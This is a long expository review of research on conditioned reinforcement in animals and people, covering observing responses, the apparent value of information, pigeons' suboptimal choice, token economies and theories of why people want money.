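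Experimenters can keep animals working for a cue almost indefinitely if they still provide a little food. In a second-order schedule, the animal completes a stint of work for a brief cue, and food comes only after several stints. Roger Kelleher (1966) had pigeons complete fifteen four-minute intervals in a row, so they could eat once an hour at most. Each interval ended with a 0.7-second white flash, and the last also ended with food. The pigeons pecked vigorously, although Gollub's had given up even with food available every five minutes. This seems to be because Kelleher's pigeons saw the same flash after every interval and again with the food, while Gollub's early colours never appeared close in time to food. In an experiment published in 1984, two pigeons pecked for half-second glimpses of food signals for more than 300 sessions.

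Kelleher's flash was paired with food again after every fifteenth interval, and the signals in the 1984 experiment still led to food in another part of the procedure, so these results aren't evidence that the cue has become independent of food. A cue can also stop reinforcing behavior when the wait for food is too long. Chimpanzees, for example, stop working for chips when they can't exchange them soon enough.

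### Does extinction erase what was learned?

The Rescorla–Wagner rule implies that enough presentations without food will return a cue to where it started. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes this as widely accepted to be wrong, because extinguished responses can come back in several ways without new training. In spontaneous recovery, all it takes is time. In renewal, the response returns when the animal goes back to the place where it first learned, after extinction somewhere else. In reinstatement, the animal gets the food or shock again by itself, and then reacts to the cue once more. (Rigoli uses "reinstatement" for a return of the response in a different place.)

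*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes an experiment by Quirk in which groups of rats learned to fear a signal, went through extinction, and then waited in their home cages for 0 to 14 days, depending on the group. The longer they had waited, the more fear they showed. One explanation is that extinction creates a second memory of the cue as harmless or useless, which competes with the original memory.

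These effects are well established for classical conditioning, and they also occur when animals or people work directly for a reward. Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026), in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, describe both spontaneous recovery and resurgence, in which an old response returns when a newer one is no longer rewarded. *The effects of compound stimulus extinction and inhibition of noradrenaline reuptake* reports an experiment in which rats had pressed a lever for sucrose whenever a certain stimulus was on. A week after extinction, some of the pressing came back, especially to a stimulus that had been extinguished alone rather than together with another. In that experiment, though, the stimulus signalled when pressing would produce sucrose, and the rats weren't pressing to turn it on.

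Animals respond less for a conditioned reinforcer when the primary reward no longer follows it. Rigoli treats it as an open question whether a cue that has lost its power to reinforce regains it with time or in another place. A simple experiment could test this. Rats could press a lever for a light without food until they stopped, and then get a new lever for the same light in another cage, or a month later. If they pressed the new lever, the light would have only seemed to lose its value.

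Rigoli also points out that people tend to keep the ethical values they form when young, which may mean that acquired ends resist extinction. This is weak evidence, because adults usually continue to receive approval for being honest or pious, whereas in extinction the reinforcement stops.

### Reinforcers or signposts

In *Conditioned Reinforcement and Response Strength*, the psychologist Timothy Shahan (2010) questions whether conditioned reinforcers reinforce at all and explores the alternative that they are signposts, or means to an end. On this view, a pigeon pecks to turn on a red light because the light helps it find food, not because the light strengthens the peck. This would explain why the first colour in a long chain is so ineffective, since a sign that food is far away gives the pigeon little reason to keep going.

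Shahan's argument depends on what it means to strengthen a response. The obvious measure is response rate, or how often the animal responds. In *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, Nevin and Grace (2000) distinguish this from resistance to change, or how well the behaviour holds up when something disrupts it. They compare response rate to the velocity of a moving body and resistance to its mass. As *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains the theory, response rate depends on the relation between the response and its reward, while resistance depends on all the reward the animal gets in that situation. Giving a pigeon some free food should therefore make it peck more slowly but make its pecking harder to disrupt.

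If conditioned reinforcers work like food, behaviour should be harder to disrupt where they are more frequent. *Rate of conditioned reinforcement affects observing rate but not resistance to change* (Shahan, 2005) compared two situations with the same amount of food but different rates of food signals, which the animals produced by observing responses. The ratio of the signal rates was 4 to 1 in one experiment and 6 to 1 in another. The animals observed more where the signals were more frequent. Shahan then disrupted the behaviour by feeding the animals before the session, by giving free food between the two situations, or by stopping observing responses from producing the signals. Observing usually fell by a similar proportion in both situations. When the proportions differed, observing tended to fall less where signals were less frequent, the opposite of what one would expect if the signals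 strengthened the response.

A defender of conditioned reinforcement can reply that the signals may add so little to the effect of the food that even a sixfold difference is hard to detect. Tests of resistance to change can also fail to detect a difference in ordinary rewards. In *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change*, a tenfold difference in reward size did not affect how well people kept responding when the task demanded more force. But it did not affect their ordinary response rates either, so they may not have cared about the size of the reward. Shahan's animals clearly did respond to the difference in signals, so the absence of any extra resistance is stronger evidence in their case.

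The 2006 matching result is a better reply, because pigeons divided their pecks between food signals much as they divide them between sources of food. A signpost account could perhaps explain this, since a key that shows the signal more often is also the better place to look. It is less clear why pigeons would keep dividing their pecks in proportion instead of pecking only the better key, but they do the same for food on variable-interval schedules, where an occasional peck on the poorer key is worthwhile.

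Shahan also takes seriously the possibility that food itself doesn't strengthen behaviour. On that view, a rat presses a lever because it has learned that pressing leads to food, and this learning is enough to explain the pressing. If so, conditioned and primary reinforcers could still work in the same way, though neither would reinforce behaviour in the traditional sense of strengthening it.

The dispute has since turned to whether "response strength" has a definite meaning. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* (2024) points out that some researchers use the term for how often a response occurs, while others use it for a hidden quantity behind frequency, speed and persistence. In 2001, Killeen and Hall tried to estimate such a quantity statistically, but in their model overall response rate measured it without error, so it is unclear what the hidden quantity adds.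 David Palmer defends the term as a way of interpreting cases where nobody can measure the probability of a response. In some language experiments, for instance, one word makes another come to mind faster, although the number of responses is fixed. The 2024 article argues that more experiments won't settle the matter and that theorists should replace strength with a model in which consequences select among behaviours, roughly as natural selection does among organisms.

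Part of Shahan's dispute with the traditional view is about what "strength" means. The frequent signals in the 2005 experiments strengthened observing if strength means response rate, but not if it means resistance to change. But whether a cue is only a signpost is a factual question, and the devaluation experiments address it more directly. Cues that only brought a particular food to mind lost their attraction when the food lost its appeal, as signposts should, but ordinary food cues kept much of theirs, which a pure signpost account doesn't explain.

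## Information as a conditioned reinforcer

Pigeons will work to see a signal even when they can do little with the information it gives, which would be surprising if signals mattered only as guides to action. In the early 1950s the psychologist L. B. Wyckoff gave pigeons a white key to peck. During some periods, pecking brought food every 30 seconds, and during others it brought nothing. The periods alternated unpredictably, and the key looked the same in both. If the pigeon stepped on a pedal, the key turned red when food was available and green when it wasn't. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* (Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues, 2022) explains that the pedal had no effect on which schedule was running. The pigeons readily learned to step on it anyway.

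Stepping on the pedal is an observing response, like the pecks that Auge's pigeons made to see a colour. Wyckoff's pigeons may still have benefited from it, because a bird that sees green can avoid some useless pecking. Later experimenters removed this possible benefit by delivering or withholding food regardless of what the animal did after seeing the signal.

Psychologists have explained observing in two main ways. According to the information hypothesis, uncertainty is unpleasant, so anything that ends it is reinforcing. The red and green keys should then both be reinforcing, since each ends the pigeon's uncertainty. According to the good-news hypothesis, the red key is an ordinary conditioned reinforcer because food has followed it, and the pigeon steps on the pedal in the hope of seeing the red key. But the green key should then put the pigeon off. If green repelled the bird as much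 as red attracted it, the two effects would cancel out, so this hypothesis has to assume that green has the weaker effect.

The information hypothesis also predicts that animals will prefer signals most strongly when food and no food are equally likely, because the animals are most uncertain then. Roper and Zentall tested this prediction with pigeons in 1999, and their results did not support it.

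### When the only signal is bad news

A more direct test is to let the animal produce only the signal for no food. In several experiments, mostly from the 1970s, pigeons would not keep observing for this signal alone, which favoured the good-news hypothesis. However, according to an abstract reproduced by Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, pigeons did keep working for a red light that meant no food, but only when pecking the food key during no-food periods would lose them food later, which made the warning useful.

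Rats gave a different result when Ajuwon and colleagues let 24 of them choose between two levers. Each lever produced sugar pellets half the time, after a ten-second wait. During the wait, one lever always played one of two sounds that didn't predict whether food was coming. The other lever was informative, in a different way for each group of eight rats. For the first group, one sound meant food and another meant no food. The second group heard a sound only when no food was coming, and the third only when food was coming. By the end of training, the three groups chose the informative lever 99.8%, 90% and 98.8% of the time, respectively.

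The second group could still get good news even though it never heard a signal for food, so its 90% preference is weaker support for the information hypothesis than it appears. A rat that presses the informative lever and hears nothing can learn that silence there means food. Ajuwon and colleagues found that the rats did learn this, since they spent more time with their heads in the food tray during the silence than during the bad-news sound. These rats also took longer to develop their preference, which they shouldn't have done if only the removal of uncertainty mattered. Animals generally find it harder to learn that the absence of something predicts food than that its presence does, which would explain the delay.

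Experiments with people support this reading. Fantino and Silberberg (2010) found in three experiments that people preferred no news to occasional bad news. In a fourth, people preferred the bad news, but in that experiment, seeing no change after choosing it reliably meant good news. When Fantino and Silberberg weakened that connection, preferences fell between these two results. The pigeons in the older experiments may have had more trouble recognizing that no change meant good news, because an unchanged key looks like one the bird hasn't yet checked.

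### Monkeys and dopamine neurons

The information hypothesis came back into favour largely because of work on monkeys. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009) describes an experiment in which two thirsty macaques learned to choose between coloured targets by looking at them. A few seconds after choosing, the monkey got a large or a small drink of water, with equal probability whichever target it had chosen. One target led to a shape that showed how big the drink would be, while the other led to a shape unrelated to the drink's size. Within days, one monkey was choosing the informative target about 80% of the time and the other nearly always.

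The monkeys might have used the warning to get ready, for instance by tensing their cheeks to enjoy the water more. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka therefore added a second shape, which always showed the size of the drink well before it arrived. The monkeys could now choose only between finding out at once and finding out a little later. They still preferred to find out at once, and they switched targets when the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours.

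Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also recorded from 47 cells that they took to be dopamine neurons, which typically fire more when things turn out better than expected and less when they turn out worse. These neurons responded to the size of the drink in the usual way. They also tended to fire more when the informative target appeared and less when only the uninformative one appeared, although both promised the same amount of water on average. In the monkey whose choices varied, this difference in firing was larger on days when its preference was stronger (a correlation of 0.44).

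So the neurons seem to respond to an opportunity to find out as if it were valuable, but this doesn't show why it is valuable. The good-news hypothesis could still explain the response. As Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka point out, the shape that signals a large drink could be reinforcing enough to outweigh the disappointment of the other shape, and the neurons would then respond to the informative target because it sometimes leads to that shape.

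### Giving up food for a signal

In all these experiments, the subjects gave up little or nothing to get the signals. In 2010 Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall gave pigeons a choice in which the informative signals came with less food. One option led to a red light 20% of the time and a blue light 80% of the time. Food always followed red after ten seconds and never followed blue. The other option led to a green or a yellow light, and food followed each of these half the time. The pigeons strongly preferred the first option, even though it yields only 20 meals per hundred choices, 60% fewer than the 50 from the second.

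Information theory measures what the pigeon gets in return. The uncertainty about an outcome, in bits, is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible result. For the first option this is −(0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 0.8 × log₂ 0.8), or 0.72 bits, and the red or blue light removes all of it. For the second option the uncertainty is a full bit, but the green and yellow lights remove none, because the chance of food is one half before the light comes on and one half afterwards. The pigeon therefore gives up 0.3 of a meal per choice for 0.72 bits of information that it can't use.

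It doesn't follow that pigeons put a price on bits. Smith, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons*, trained ten pigeons on a simpler version, in which the informative option led either to a light that guaranteed food or to ten seconds of darkness and no food. The other option always paid half the time. In successive phases they made the light rarer:

| Chance of the food light | Information | Meals lost per 100 choices | Choice of informative option |
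|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 0 | 89% |
| 25% | 0.81 bits | 25 | 87% |
| 12.5% | 0.54 bits | 37.5 | 80% |

The pigeons' preference hardly changed, even though the information fell by almost half and the share of food they gave up for it rose from zero to three quarters. *Do goldfish like to be informed?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an even more extreme case in starlings, which preferred a signalled option rewarded 5% of the time to an unsignalled one rewarded 50% of the time. The signals conveyed only 0.29 bits.

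The signals seem to cause the losses. In *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons* (2017), pigeons offered a risky option earned an average of 91.5 rewards when its outcomes were unsignalled and 51.2 when they were signalled.

### Four explanations of the pigeons' choice

Smith and colleagues explain their results with the stimulus value hypothesis, which holds that a pigeon judges an option by how well its best signal predicts food and largely ignores how often that signal appears. The red light is always followed by food, while the green and yellow lights are followed by food only half the time, so the pigeon prefers the option with the red light. In an earlier experiment, Smith and Zentall gave pigeons a choice between an option that always produced a light guaranteeing food and one that did so only half the time. The pigeons were indifferent, although the first option yielded twice as much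 food. Smith and colleagues later improved the unsignalled option. The pigeons' preference for the other option did not decline when the unsignalled option's light meant a 75% chance of food, but it did when that light guaranteed food.

This hypothesis doesn't account for time, but the length of the choice phase strongly affects which option pigeons prefer. McDevitt, Pisklak and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal context effects on suboptimal choice*, offered pigeons the usual 20% and 50% options but varied the length of the choice phase. When a single peck was enough to make a choice, the pigeons took the 20% option 92% of the time. When they had to wait an average of 30 seconds for a peck to count, they took it only 20% of the time. In a second experiment, with shorter waits for food, they took it 96% of the time when the choice phase averaged 1.7 seconds and 6% of the time when it averaged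 35 seconds. The lights predicted food equally well, and gave the same number of bits, whether the choice phase was long or short.

McDevitt and colleagues had predicted the reversal with their Signal for Good News (SiGN) model, which extends Fantino's delay-reduction theory to food that may not come. When food is both delayed and uncertain, a light that guarantees food is a large improvement on what the pigeon could otherwise expect, and so provides extra conditioned reinforcement. As in Fantino's theory, a long choice phase shrinks the advantage of the better light, so the pigeon's choice depends more on how often each option delivers food. The model has no free parameters, which makes its successful prediction more impressive, although similar pigeon data had shaped the model. SiGN also fits 128 results from 33 earlier publications on pigeons and starlings.

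In *Conditioned reinforcement and information theory reconsidered* (2015), Timothy Shahan and Paul Cunningham kept the idea of information but redefined it as how much a signal reduces uncertainty about the time until food. If food arrives at random, a signal that halves the expected wait carries one bit. In Auge's experiment, the colour for the one-minute schedule carried about 1.6 bits by this measure, because it cut the expected wait to a third. The theory's predictions are very similar to Fantino's. For suboptimal choice, Cunningham and Shahan later added a competition between this information and the rate of food, in which information outweighs food rate when the signal comes soon after the choice and the food much later. McDevitt and colleagues report that this model can fit their results too, but only with settings quite different from those that fitted earlier experiments.

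The remaining explanation, proposed in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (Iigaya, Story and colleagues, 2016), is that an animal enjoys looking forward to a reward, and that a pleasant surprise makes the anticipation stronger. A rare red light is a big surprise, so the pigeon savours the next ten seconds much more than it would under a green light. Bad news could make the wait worse in the same way, so the theory requires savouring to outweigh dread. The theory explains why longer delays make animals more interested in advance information, since they have more time to enjoy it. But we can't directly observe whether a pigeon is enjoying the wait, and the SiGN model predicts the same effect of delay without referring to enjoyment.

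### Rats, people, mice and goldfish

Results with rats have been inconsistent. Several experiments found that rats, unlike pigeons, chose the option with more food, but others found that rats would give up at least 20% of their food for signals. Delay may be part of the reason, since Cunningham and Shahan found that rats preferred the option with signals when the wait for food was long enough. Rats also seem to mind bad news more than pigeons do. Averages may also hide differences between individuals. *A Common Stay-on-Goal Mechanism in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (2025) divided rats by their choices late in training into those that preferred information, those that avoided it and those that didn't care, and found these tendencies stable.

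McDevitt and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave up money or accepted pain to learn an outcome early, even though they couldn't use the information. Iigaya, Hauser and colleagues (2020), in *The value of what's to come*, told people the chance of seeing a rewarding picture and how long they would have to wait, from 1 to 40 seconds, and let them choose whether to learn the outcome immediately. Participants generally preferred to, and longer delays can strengthen this preference. Brain recordings haven't established the reason for it. Brydevall, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking*, found electrical brain responses to unexpected information, but concluded that their results fit either an intrinsic value of information or the savouring theory.

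In July 2026, Jennifer Bussell and colleagues reported in *Nature Neuroscience* that mice also prefer advance information about a reward. Thirsty mice could poke their noses into either of two ports with the same chance of water, but only one released odours that signalled whether water was coming. Thau (2026), in *Wouldn't you like to know?*, reports that they chose this port 78% of the time, and still preferred it when it gave up to 4 to 6 microlitres less water. About 20% of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded differently when the mice expected information, according to *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, and the pattern differed from the one for the expected amount of water. This is evidence that the mouse brain doesn't simply treat information as extra water, though the neurons could still be responding to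 the prospect of the odour that signals water.

Goldfish are so far the exception to this preference for information. Ajuwon and colleagues gave eight goldfish more than 500 choices each between a signalled and an unsignalled option, both of which gave food half the time, and found no preference. The fish had learned the signals, since they stayed near the feeder after the signal for food and swam away after the signal for no food. Because goldfish can learn to work for conditioned reinforcers, Ajuwon and colleagues argue that conditioned reinforcement isn't enough to produce a preference for information, and that some birds and mammals may have evolved a separate interest in it.

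Another of their results weakens this argument. When the fish could choose directly between the signals, they were indifferent between one that guaranteed food and one that meant an even chance of food, but avoided the one that meant no food. The good-news hypothesis predicts a preference for information only if the good signal is worth more than the ambiguous one. It apparently wasn't for these fish, so the hypothesis predicts what they did. The five-second wait may also have been too short.

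### Whether the signal is still a means

Giving up food for a signal is strong evidence that an animal values the signal for itself, because the signal brings no extra food to make up for the loss. McDevitt and colleagues' results are hard to explain by the usual objections, that the animal may not know what it is losing or may be acting from habit. Their pigeons had to take each option by itself on two trials out of three, so they had plenty of experience of both, and the same birds switched to the option that gave more food when the choice phase grew longer.

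On the weaker reading, the pigeon wants only food but misjudges how much it will get. If it gives little weight to trials in which the signal means no food, an option that gives food 20% of the time with a reliable signal looks certain, while a 50% option looks like a gamble. The red light would still be a means to food, but the pigeon would misjudge how good a means it is. In *Pavlovian-Instrumental Interaction in 'Observing Behavior'*, Beierholm and Dayan (2010) defend the related view that classical conditioning biases the animal's choices and that we need not suppose the animal values information.

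Marco Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest why evolution might have left such a bias in place. In the wild, a starling that can tell its prey is about to escape will normally give up and look elsewhere, so it doesn't waste time after bad news. In the laboratory the bird has to wait, but it may still not count that time. Bromberg-Martin, Merel and Monosov (2026), in *Why do we seek information about the future?*, argue more broadly that animals evolved to value information because it helps them with many problems in nature. That would explain how animals came to value information, but they could still now want it for its own sake.

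Devaluation could help separate these readings. If pigeons want the red light only because they overestimate the food it brings, they should stop preferring it once they no longer want food. *Hungry pigeons prefer sooner rare food over later likely food* (2024) comes closest to this test. Its pigeons could work to get food sooner, to make it more likely, or to find out sooner whether it was coming. When hungry, they preferred getting food sooner and were indifferent between the other two options. After being fed, they were indifferent between all three. If early information had value independent of hunger, the fed pigeons should have preferred it.

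## Tokens and money as generalized reinforcers

Mill's example of a means that had become an end was money. Unlike a light or a sound, money can be kept, and its owner can decide when to spend it and on what. In the 1930s the American psychologists John Wolfe and John Cowles gave chimpanzees a simple kind of money, poker chips that the animals could exchange for food. Psychologists call such objects tokens.

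### Chimpanzees and poker chips

Wolfe (1936) taught chimpanzees to put chips into a vending machine that gave food for white chips and nothing for brass ones. The chimpanzees came to prefer the white chips and stopped depositing the brass ones.

A 1947 article in Natural History describes a machine that let a chimpanzee take one grape each time it lifted a handle. Wolfe later filled the machine with white chips, which the chimpanzees could exchange for one grape each. They worked as readily for the chips as they had for grapes, and would lift very heavy weights to get them. They did no work when the machine contained brass slugs, so they weren't working just to have something to handle.

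Cowles (1937) compared tokens with food as rewards for learning new behaviour and for maintaining it. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite his work, among other evidence, as showing that chimpanzees respond similarly to tokens and food. But the chimpanzees could still exchange each token for food, so even one that wanted only food had reason to work for tokens.

Another of Wolfe's experiments suggests that the animals wanted tokens for what they could buy. *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy* (DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues, 2014) describes how he let three chimpanzees choose between yellow chips, which bought water, and black chips, which bought peanuts. He kept them short of water, then of food, for two days at a time. They generally chose the chips that bought what they lacked. The effect was even stronger in other chimpanzees that had gone a full day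 without one commodity and received a free helping of the other.

The value of a chip therefore depended heavily on the animal's current needs, as expected if the chip is a means to something else. But the animal was choosing between two useful chips, so its choice doesn't show whether a black chip was worth anything to a thirsty chimpanzee. To test that, Wolfe would have had to offer it a choice between a black chip and a brass one.

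Chips also lost their power when the chimpanzees had to save them for too long. In 1957 Roger Kelleher raised the number of chips that chimpanzees had to collect before they could exchange any. At six chips they worked irregularly, and at eight they stopped. This wasn't a fixed limit, because in an experiment he published the following year chimpanzees saved fifty chips before each exchange. Still, a chimpanzee that wanted chips for themselves should not have minded holding on to eight of them. (Animal trainers did later describe raccoons that wouldn't let go of their coins, but sign-tracking may explain that.)

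### Skinner's claim about generalized reinforcers

Each of Wolfe's chips bought only one thing. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), Skinner argued that a reinforcer tied to several needs would be more powerful. A chip that buys only peanuts is of little use to a chimpanzee that has just eaten, but someone with money nearly always lacks something it will buy. Skinner called these generalized reinforcers and thought they would work whatever the person currently needed. He counted attention and approval among them, since people tend to reward us when they are paying attention to us and approve of what we do.

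A generalized reinforcer could have this property and still be only a means to other things, as a pocket knife is useful for many jobs. It is harder to tell whether the reinforcer keeps its value for an animal that needs none of the things it can be exchanged for.

Experimenters took a long time to test even the easier claim. Two attempts in 1966 found only weak and temporary effects, perhaps because they used a brief signal that ended before the food or water arrived. DeFulio and colleagues used tokens that stayed in view until the pigeon spent them.

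Their chamber had a food dispenser at one end and a water dispenser at the other, half a metre apart. The tokens were small lamps. A peck on one key lit a lamp, and a set number of pecks on another key started an exchange period. Each peck then turned off a lamp and gave the pigeon three seconds' access to grain or 0.8 millilitres of water. Green lamps could be exchanged only for grain, red lamps only for water, and white lamps for either. The pigeon earned tokens at the food end in half of the rounds and at the water end in the rest. White tokens were available at both ends, but green ones only at the food end and red ones only at the water end.

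In one experiment, six pigeons were short of water but had free grain in their home cages. At the food end of the chamber, they earned about twice as many white tokens as green ones, then usually crossed to the other end and exchanged the white ones for water, as thirsty birds would be expected to do. At the water end, red and white tokens each required one peck and could be exchanged for the same water, yet the pigeons earned an average of 3.65 white tokens for every red one. Since the birds had plenty of food at home, this is the best evidence in the experiment that a link with a second reward adds to a token's value. But one pigeon earned ten times as many white tokens as red ones, while another earned only a third as many white as red. In a separate experiment in the same chamber, when every token required one peck, the pigeons showed no consistent preference for any colour.

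That experiment also varied the number of pecks needed to earn each type of token. When white tokens required more pecks, the pigeons earned fewer of them and more of the others. When red and green tokens required more, the pigeons switched to white. Economists call goods that can replace each other substitutes. Hungry pigeons stopped earning green tokens completely when each required 25 pecks, but sometimes kept earning white ones until the requirement approached 100.

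DeFulio and colleagues suggest that the white tokens may have been more effective reinforcers, but the layout of the chamber offers a simpler explanation. When green tokens took more work to earn, a hungry pigeon could always get grain with the easier white ones. But it had no other way to get grain during the rounds at the water end if white tokens took more work, so it had a good reason to work harder for them.

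The same experiment comes close to testing whether pigeons would work for tokens they didn't need. The pigeons sometimes earned tokens for whichever commodity they had free access to at home, but rarely when a token required more than one peck. Even then, they may have been working for the food or water itself, because pigeons tend to want the two together.

### How the general token ranked

Tan and Hackenberg, in *Pigeons' Demand and Preference for Specific and Generalized Conditioned Reinforcers* (2015), compared the three types of token over a much wider range of prices. They trained six new pigeons to peck coloured squares on a touchscreen, and each colour meant the same as before. In the tests of white tokens, the pigeons had to earn all their food and water during the session, so they needed both.

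The price of a token rose from one session to the next, starting at one peck and going as high as 1,500 if the pigeon kept working. Tan and Hackenberg fitted each bird's earnings to a standard equation for demand:

log Q = log Q₀ + k(e^(−αQ₀C) − 1)

Q is the number of rewards the pigeon earns when each requires C pecks, and Q₀ is the number it earns when each requires almost no pecks. The constant k sets the range over which Q can fall, and α measures how quickly Q falls as C rises. A small α means the pigeon keeps working for rewards even when C is high. The equation also gives a peak price, the value of C at which the pigeon pecks the most in total. In another test, the number of pecks required rose after every reward within a session, and Tan and Hackenberg recorded the last requirement the pigeon met.

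| Average for six pigeons | Food token | General token | Water token |
|---|---|---|---|
| α, in millionths | 5.2 | 8.6 | 18.3 |
| Peak price, on a standardized scale | 331 | 215 | 99 |
| Last price paid within a session, in pecks | 280 | 207 | 214 |

General tokens ranked between food and water tokens on the first two measures. The differences in the last row were not statistically reliable. When the pigeons could choose between two types at the same price, they preferred food tokens to general ones and general ones to water tokens. General tokens ranked first only in the number earned at the lowest price, and that advantage disappeared when food tokens were also available.

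The pigeons' use of the general (white) tokens explains the ranking. They mostly exchanged them for water when the alternative was a food token, and for food when the alternative was a water token. A general token therefore substituted for whichever specific token was missing, and had roughly the same value. Exchanging it also took an extra peck, which may have put it at a slight disadvantage.

These results support Skinner's claim that a generalized reinforcer works across different needs, but not the idea that it is always stronger than a specific one. They are also what one would expect if the pigeons valued the white token only for what it could be exchanged for. If it had additional value of its own, it should have been at least as strong a reinforcer as the food token, which could be exchanged for one of the same two things.

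### Monkeys that trade

*Preference transitivity* means that an animal that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Preference Transitivity and Symbolic Representation in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)* tests whether five capuchins' choices between tokens worked like their choices between the foods the tokens stood for. It concludes that the monkeys treated the tokens as symbols for food and didn't just hand them over out of habit. But using symbols made the task harder, and the tokens never had the status money has for people.

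Free-ranging macaques around the Uluwatu Temple in Bali steal objects from visitors and return them in exchange for food. An abstract reproduced by Behaviorist Book Club reports that success at this varies with age, which suggests that the monkeys learn it from experience. Among older monkeys, the value of the stolen object was also related to which foods they accepted or rejected. The macaques seem to hold out for better food when they have something that people badly want back. Although this trading is sophisticated, the monkeys' willingness to give up the objects for food suggests that they have little attachment to the objects themselves.

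### Token economies for people

In the 1960s the psychologists Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin set up a token economy on a psychiatric ward. *Token reinforcement* (Hackenberg, 2018) describes how adult patients earned tokens for doing jobs and looking after themselves. Three times a day they could exchange the tokens for things like cigarettes, snacks and passes to leave the grounds. Classrooms, prisons and clinics later adopted similar systems.

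Tokens could have a very large effect on behaviour. In one of Ayllon and Azrin's experiments, 44 patients together did about 45 hours of ward work a day while they earned tokens for it. When the staff gave them the same number of tokens whether they worked or not, the total gradually fell to almost nothing. It recovered when patients had to earn their tokens again.

This shows that the patients had been working for tokens and hadn't come to value the work for itself. It doesn't show why they wanted tokens, because the patients could spend them throughout. In 1972 Alan Kazdin and Richard Bootzin reviewed similar programmes and found that gains usually faded when the tokens stopped, unless staff took special steps to preserve those gains. People may even lose interest in something they used to enjoy after rewards for it end. But all this evidence is about the behaviour that the tokens rewarded.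 To learn whether the patients valued the tokens themselves, Ayllon and Azrin would have had to close the ward shop and see whether anyone still worked for tokens.

Researchers have also found it hard to compare tokens with the things they buy. *Comparing the Reinforcing Efficacy of Tokens and Primary Reinforcers* (2020) points out that earlier studies found similar effects, but that participants in the token conditions also received the primary reinforcers. A 2023 experiment was designed to separate the two by comparing primary reinforcers, tokens that had been paired with them, and unpaired tokens. Participants had to do more and more work for each reward. According to the abstract at Behaviorist Book Club, paired tokens could act as reinforcers, but less consistently than the primary ones.

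### Money as a tool and money as a drug

Money is the token with the longest history and the most uses, so it is the most likely to have gained a value of its own. Lea and Webley argue in *Money as tool, money as drug* (2006) that it has. According to what they call Tool Theory, people want money only because they can exchange it for other things. According to Drug Theory, money also affects people directly by imitating some natural reward, without providing the benefit that made that reward worth seeking during evolution.

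By "drug" they don't mean that money is a chemical or that it has to be addictive. Saccharin is a drug in their sense, because it tastes sweet without providing the energy of sugar. So is a novel that makes a reader cry over people who don't exist. Lea and Webley think that money may similarly satisfy a human instinct to trade, and perhaps also the pleasure that children take in playing with small objects. They don't reject Tool Theory, but they think it leaves several things unexplained:

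- In 1947 Bruner and Goodman found that children overestimate the size of coins compared with similar objects. People in Britain later remembered coins as larger under their old names than under the names they got when the currency went decimal, although the coins were identical.
- People respond partly to the face value of money and not just to what it will buy, a mistake known as money illusion.
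- New forms of money often arouse hostility. When Britain replaced its pound note with a coin in 1983, the press reacted angrily, and one experiment found that people spent the coins faster than notes.
- Money is often an unacceptable gift, even though the recipient could use it to buy exactly what they want.
- Some people hoard money far beyond any use they could have for it.

Only some of these findings are about wanting money. A child who overestimates a coin's size may be paying it special attention because of what it can buy. The embarrassment of giving cash to one's mother shows that money has a social meaning, but that meaning makes people avoid using money, and a tool can also be wrong for a particular job. People who respond to face value may simply find it hard to adjust for inflation. Hoarding is the most relevant case, but Don Ross and David Spurrett reply in a commentary published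 with the article that true miserliness is extremely rare. They also object that the distinction applies to nearly everything, since people eat and have sex for reasons largely unrelated to survival or reproduction.

Several commentators argued that people want money for the status it brings, which Lea and Webley class as a version of Tool Theory. Siegfried Dewitte accepted Drug Theory but thought that money appeals to a need for independence from other people, not to an instinct to trade. This would explain why people value money even when they have more than they can spend. But if money brings status or independence, a rich man who keeps working for money he will never spend may still be using it as a means to those things. This is a serious difficulty for anyone trying to show that money has become an end, because an experimenter can't devalue everything that money might bring in the way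 that one or two injections can devalue a rat's pellets.

Romanowich, Fantino and Stolarz-Fantino defended the traditional account, arguing that money is a generalized reinforcer and loses its power through extinction when people can no longer buy things with it. During the German inflation of 1923, people burned banknotes as kindling. Lea and Webley accept that people quickly abandon a collapsed currency, but note that a few keep old money and that people in countries with high inflation still want dollars. Wanting dollars fits Tool Theory at least as well, since people can still buy things with them.

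In their response, Lea and Webley made the stronger objection that almost nobody had linked a token to more than one reward in animals, so Skinner's explanation of money was mostly speculation. They added that token economies for people couldn't supply the missing evidence, because the patients already understood money. The pigeon experiments have since partly answered this objection by showing that animals can learn to use a general token, but they haven't shown that its value becomes independent of need.

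An experiment with German students, described in a commentary by Arthur Markman and colleagues, suggests that even money falls short of that independence. They approached smokers after a long lecture and let half of them smoke, while the others got only coffee, which increased their craving. All of them could buy 25-pfennig tickets for a raffle to be drawn a week later. The prize was either three cartons of cigarettes or about the same value in cash. The craving smokers were slightly more likely than the others to buy tickets for the cigarettes, but they rarely bought tickets for the cash, which the others bought fairly often.

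Markman and colleagues took this as support for Drug Theory, since someone who sees money as a tool should realize that it buys cigarettes. But if money had a value of its own, it is not obvious why wanting a cigarette would reduce that value. A strong craving may just make people think less about everything else, including what they could do with the cash.

### Evidence from the brain and from choices

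Brain scans seem at first to favour Drug Theory. In 2001 Hans Breiter and colleagues found that the prospect of winning money activated some of the same brain areas as cocaine does in people addicted to it, including the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in reward. In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues found that the chance to get money right away activated areas associated with immediate reward. Lea and Webley consider this result significant because the money came as vouchers for an online bookshop, so the participants would have to wait days for anything they bought.

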